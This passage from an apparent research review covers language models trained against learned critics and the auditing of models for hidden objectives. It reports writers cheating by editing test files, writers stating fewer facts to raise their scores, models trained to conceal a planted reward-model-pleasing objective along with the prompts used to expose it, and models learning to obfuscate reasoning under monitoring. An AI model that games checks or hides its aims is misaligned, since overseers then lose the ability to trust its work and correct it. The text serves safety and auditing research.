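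1. The writer produces a biography of four or eight sentences.
2. The critic picks one sentence and names a fact in it that is probably false.
3. A program confirms that the sentence really contains that fact. Otherwise the critic could win by inventing a false claim.
4. A second program checks the fact against Wikipedia.
5. If the fact is false, the critic earns the reward. If it's true, the writer does.

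A language model can be trained against a learned critic using the min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers, with the critic in place of their fixed search. This only works as intended if the critic can find the model's failures. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

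For programs, the critic writes a test input, and the outside check compares the new program's output with a reference program's. Another language model wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept those that did well on the original tests. The new program is therefore judged "correct" when it agrees with a program that is probably right.

Ding and colleagues' critic generates rubrics, which are lists of 9 to 11 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. The writer and the critic share one base model, but each has its own small set of additional weights. For every question, the writer produces four answers and the critic produces four rubrics. A separate, frozen judge model determines which criteria each answer meets. The writer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics.

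The critic's reward has four equal parts. One is the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives the four answers. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.22, while four scores of 0.9 have none, so a rubric that every answer satisfies receives no reward for this part. The other parts reward varied criteria, similarity to an expert's rubric, and improvement when the writer revises its answers using the rubric. The critic is therefore rewarded for distinguishing between answers rather than for making them fail, which makes it a milder opponent than the critic in *RLAC*.

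A 4-billion-parameter writer trained this way earned 36.6 percent of the available points on hard medical questions, compared with 27.8 percent after training on the experts' fixed rubrics. When Ding and colleagues removed the experts' rubrics from the critic's reward, the score on the same test fell only to 34.0 percent, but the score on a second medical test fell from 60.5 to 41.7 percent, below the model's 56.0 percent before any of this training. Without the experts' rubrics, the criteria apparently became too specific to the training questions. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

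Damani and colleagues' critic is the closest to a GAN's discriminator. It estimates the probability $D$ that an output came from a set of demonstrations and not from the writer. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}D & \text{if the output passes an outside check,}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

A correct bug fix with a $D$ of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, and a wrong one with a $D$ of 0.9 gets none. Accuracy on bug fixing rose from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as with the outside check alone. But the writer trained with the critic made edits about as small as those of human programmers, whereas the one trained without it learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to in its prompt.

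For stories, the outside check was a language model that compared each story with one written by a person. The story-writing model's win rate rose from 2 to 22 percent, according to a second, stronger judge. Training without the critic gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of the human ones.

### How much the critic's own learning adds

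If co-adaptation matters, training a model with a critic that keeps learning should produce a different model than training it with a frozen critic. Liu and colleagues' solver scored 56.3 percent after ordinary training on final answers, 58.6 percent with a frozen critic added, and 61.3 percent when the critic learned too. The critic's learning accounts for 2.7 of the 5.0 points gained over ordinary training. On the 2025 competition, it added 2.3 points.

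In *RLAC*'s programming experiment, tests from the frozen critic exposed a real error 42.3 percent of the time at first, but only 33.9 percent after three rounds. The rate stayed above 39 percent for a critic that kept learning. This is what one would expect if the writer had adapted to the frozen critic. The choice of critic had little effect on the finished writer, which solved 93.3 percent of a standard set of 164 problems when trained with the learning critic and 92.1 percent with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

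When a smaller writer was trained on biographies against the frozen critic, 82.5 percent of its facts were correct, compared with 81.7 percent when it was trained against the learning critic. But the writer trained against the frozen critic had raised its score partly by stating less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while training against the learning critic raised the average to 21.6.

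Ding and colleagues found that even a frozen rubric critic gave better results than the experts' fixed rubrics, and that training the critic improved the results further. They suggest that the writer learns more easily from criteria that come from its own base model.

So co-adaptation changes the writer, sometimes in ways the main score doesn't show. But in the mathematics and biography tests, most of the improvement in that score also appeared with a frozen critic. Researchers would need only one version of the critic to explain that part of the improvement.

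### Protecting the critic from forgetting

A GAN's discriminator can forget how to recognise fakes that its generator has stopped making. Damani and colleagues took three measures to prevent this and to keep training stable:

- The critic trains on old outputs as well as new ones. Half of the writer's outputs in each batch come from a store of recent ones, and half from a random sample of everything so far.
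- It trains only on outputs that pass the outside check. Its score for a wrong answer never affects the reward, so learning to recognise wrong answers would be wasted effort.
- It stops learning while it classifies at least 80 percent of the latest batch correctly, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the writer.

The critic also trains alone for the first 20 steps. Damani and colleagues say that these measures reduced the instability without eliminating it.

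The first measure may explain why the writer rarely cheated on number puzzles when trained with the critic. In these puzzles, the writer has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the file that tests it. It can cheat by changing the test file. After training with the outside check alone, the writer cheated more than 96 percent of the time. With the critic, it cheated about 1 percent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. In that run, the cheating rate climbed around step 30 and then quickly dropped. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the writer.

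However, 10 percent of the demonstrations, which came from o4-mini, also cheated by changing the test file. If half of the writer's passing solutions cheat, and the critic scores solutions only on whether they cheat, the formula for the best discriminator gives a cheating solution a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.64. But if only 2 percent of the writer's passing solutions cheat, a cheating solution scores 0.83 and an honest one 0.48. Cheating would then score higher again, so the rate should have climbed back to at least 10 percent, but it didn't.

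The store of old outputs might be the reason. Suppose that cheating makes up 2 percent of the recent outputs but 30 percent of the random sample, which still contains the burst of cheating from around step 30. The critic then trains on a mixture with 16 percent cheating. A cheating solution scores 0.38 and an honest one 0.52, so honest solutions keep scoring higher long after the writer has nearly stopped cheating. Alternatively, the critic may have been far from ideal. Training without the random sample would help to decide between these explanations, but Damani and colleagues don't report such a run. If the store is responsible, the writer's honesty depends on a record of its old behaviour, and nobody could learn this by inspecting the finished writer.

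### Do written criteria explain what the writer learned?

The critics' notes differ in how closely they relate to the reward. In *RLAC*, the named fact and the result of the check are the complete reason for the reward. In Ding and colleagues' system, the reason is four rubrics and the judge's decisions about them. Someone who kept these records could look up why any answer earned its reward, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model.

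The rationales in Liu and colleagues' system come after the mark and have no such connection to the reward. The researchers cut the critic off after 128 tokens during training to save time, so most of each rationale was missing. The solver still scored 61.3 percent, about the same as the 60.8 percent it scored when the critic could finish.

One of the critic's published rationales is partly wrong. The solver had claimed that every multiple of 4 is a difference of two squares, $a^2-b^2$, with $a$ and $b$ positive whole numbers. The critic rejected this and gave a valid counterexample, 4, but described it as a case in which a quarter of the number is the square of a prime. A quarter of 4 is 1, which isn't the square of a prime, and numbers that do fit the description aren't counterexamples. For instance, 16 equals $5^2-3^2$.

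Even an accurate record of the rewards may not describe what the writer learned from them. For example, the biography writer was trained against a frozen critic, whose notes would have been a list of suspected factual errors. The notes would not have shown that the writer also learned to state fewer facts, so a reader would reasonably have concluded only that it had learned to get its facts right.

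The criteria can be unreliable too. In a late round of the biography experiment, about 60 percent of the facts that *RLAC*'s learning critic flagged passed the outside check. That check protects the writer from most of these false alarms, but someone reading only the critic's output would get an inaccurate view of the writer's mistakes.

Ding and colleagues print a rubric from training for a question about the warning signs of severe throat swelling. It deducts 7 points for listing specific medical signs, 6 for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, and 5 for avoiding medical terminology. An answer that met all four positive criteria would score the maximum of 32 points, but listing specific signs and explaining clearly when to seek emergency care would reduce its score to 19, or 59 percent. In their other printed rubric, about diets for children with ADHD, the first ten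 criteria have the same points, in the same order, as the example in the critic's prompt. Those points probably reflect the prompt more than what matters in an answer about diets.

The rubrics also predicted human preferences poorly. Ding and colleagues gave a judge 1,147 pairs of responses and had it use the trained critic's rubrics to choose the better one in each pair. With the larger critic's rubrics, the judge agreed with people 52.4 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and chance could explain the difference.

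Researchers could test whether criteria explain what a writer learned by first sorting the notes from training into types, such as wrong dates or missing safety warnings. They would then use only the notes to predict how the finished writer's answers to new questions differ from the original model's. A stronger test would repeat the training without one type of criterion and check whether the corresponding behaviour failed to develop.

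None of the three systems with written notes was tested in this way. Ding and colleagues tested whether rubrics help a model answer, and found small gains when a base model received them with the question. *RLAC* replaced the outside check's results with random ones, and the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. This shows that the notes are useless for training without reliable checks, but it does not show that they describe what the writer learned.

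Damani and colleagues' experiments come closest to the second test, although their critic writes no notes. In the story experiments, the critic normally reads a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the writer's stories swung widely during training, so changing the critic's input changed the writer's behaviour. They also measured the finished writer's habits directly by labelling 15 features of 200 stories, which doesn't depend on the critic's account.

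### Looking for an objective that researchers planted

An outside auditor may have no log of rewards or written criteria. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find out what a language model had learned. They trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, then asked teams who didn't know this to investigate it.

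The researchers invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to act on all but a few of these biases. It also exploited the remaining few, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of satisfying reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this aim.

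Four teams had three days to look for anything concerning in the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get around the model's training to conceal its objective. One such prompt has the model write the user's side of a conversation, where that training has less influence.

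This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective without access to any critic. However, researchers planted the objective rather than letting it arise from live co-training. The training data also contained documents that spelled out the biases, so auditors could find something close to the answer by searching it. A writer that had learned to exploit a real critic would leave no such documents, only outputs and scores. Researchers could test that case by training a writer against a critic with a known flaw and giving auditors the finished writer, with and without the log.

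In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues later gave the same kind of task to agents built from language models. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying they knew it. In most of their tests, the best way to extract the information was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue.

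The largest of these benchmarks is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, which the model doesn't disclose. The automated auditor did best with tools that only send prompts and read replies, although tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped. This differs from the 2025 audit, where the one team that failed had no access to the weights. That team also lacked the training data, however, so its failure didn't show that access to the weights was the deciding factor. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, which supports the worry that training on documents made the 2025 audit easier.

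All of these models have planted behaviours, so the benchmarks don't show how well the same methods would work on a behaviour that developed in competition with a critic.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Auditors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, but this is less useful if training has rewarded reasoning that looks acceptable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to pass the monitor without changing its behavior. OpenAI (September 2026) states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it does not show the chain of thought to the graders it uses in training.

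For bug fixes and number puzzles, Damani and colleagues similarly remove the reasoning before passing the output to the critic. They did this to control what the critic compares, but it also means that the critic does not directly reward the writer for reasoning that looks good. In Liu and colleagues' system, by contrast, the critic's marks on the reasoning are part of the reward. They acknowledge that a solver could learn to write steps that look plausible but have little substance, and rely on the correctness of the final answers to limit this.

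In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a critic to tell the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek-R1, then trained the solver against it. The solver never trained on Gemini's reasoning itself. Experts could tell the solver's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3 percent of the time before this training and 55.9 percent afterwards, which is close to guessing. They didn't test whether the solver now reached its answers differently or only wrote about them in a different style.
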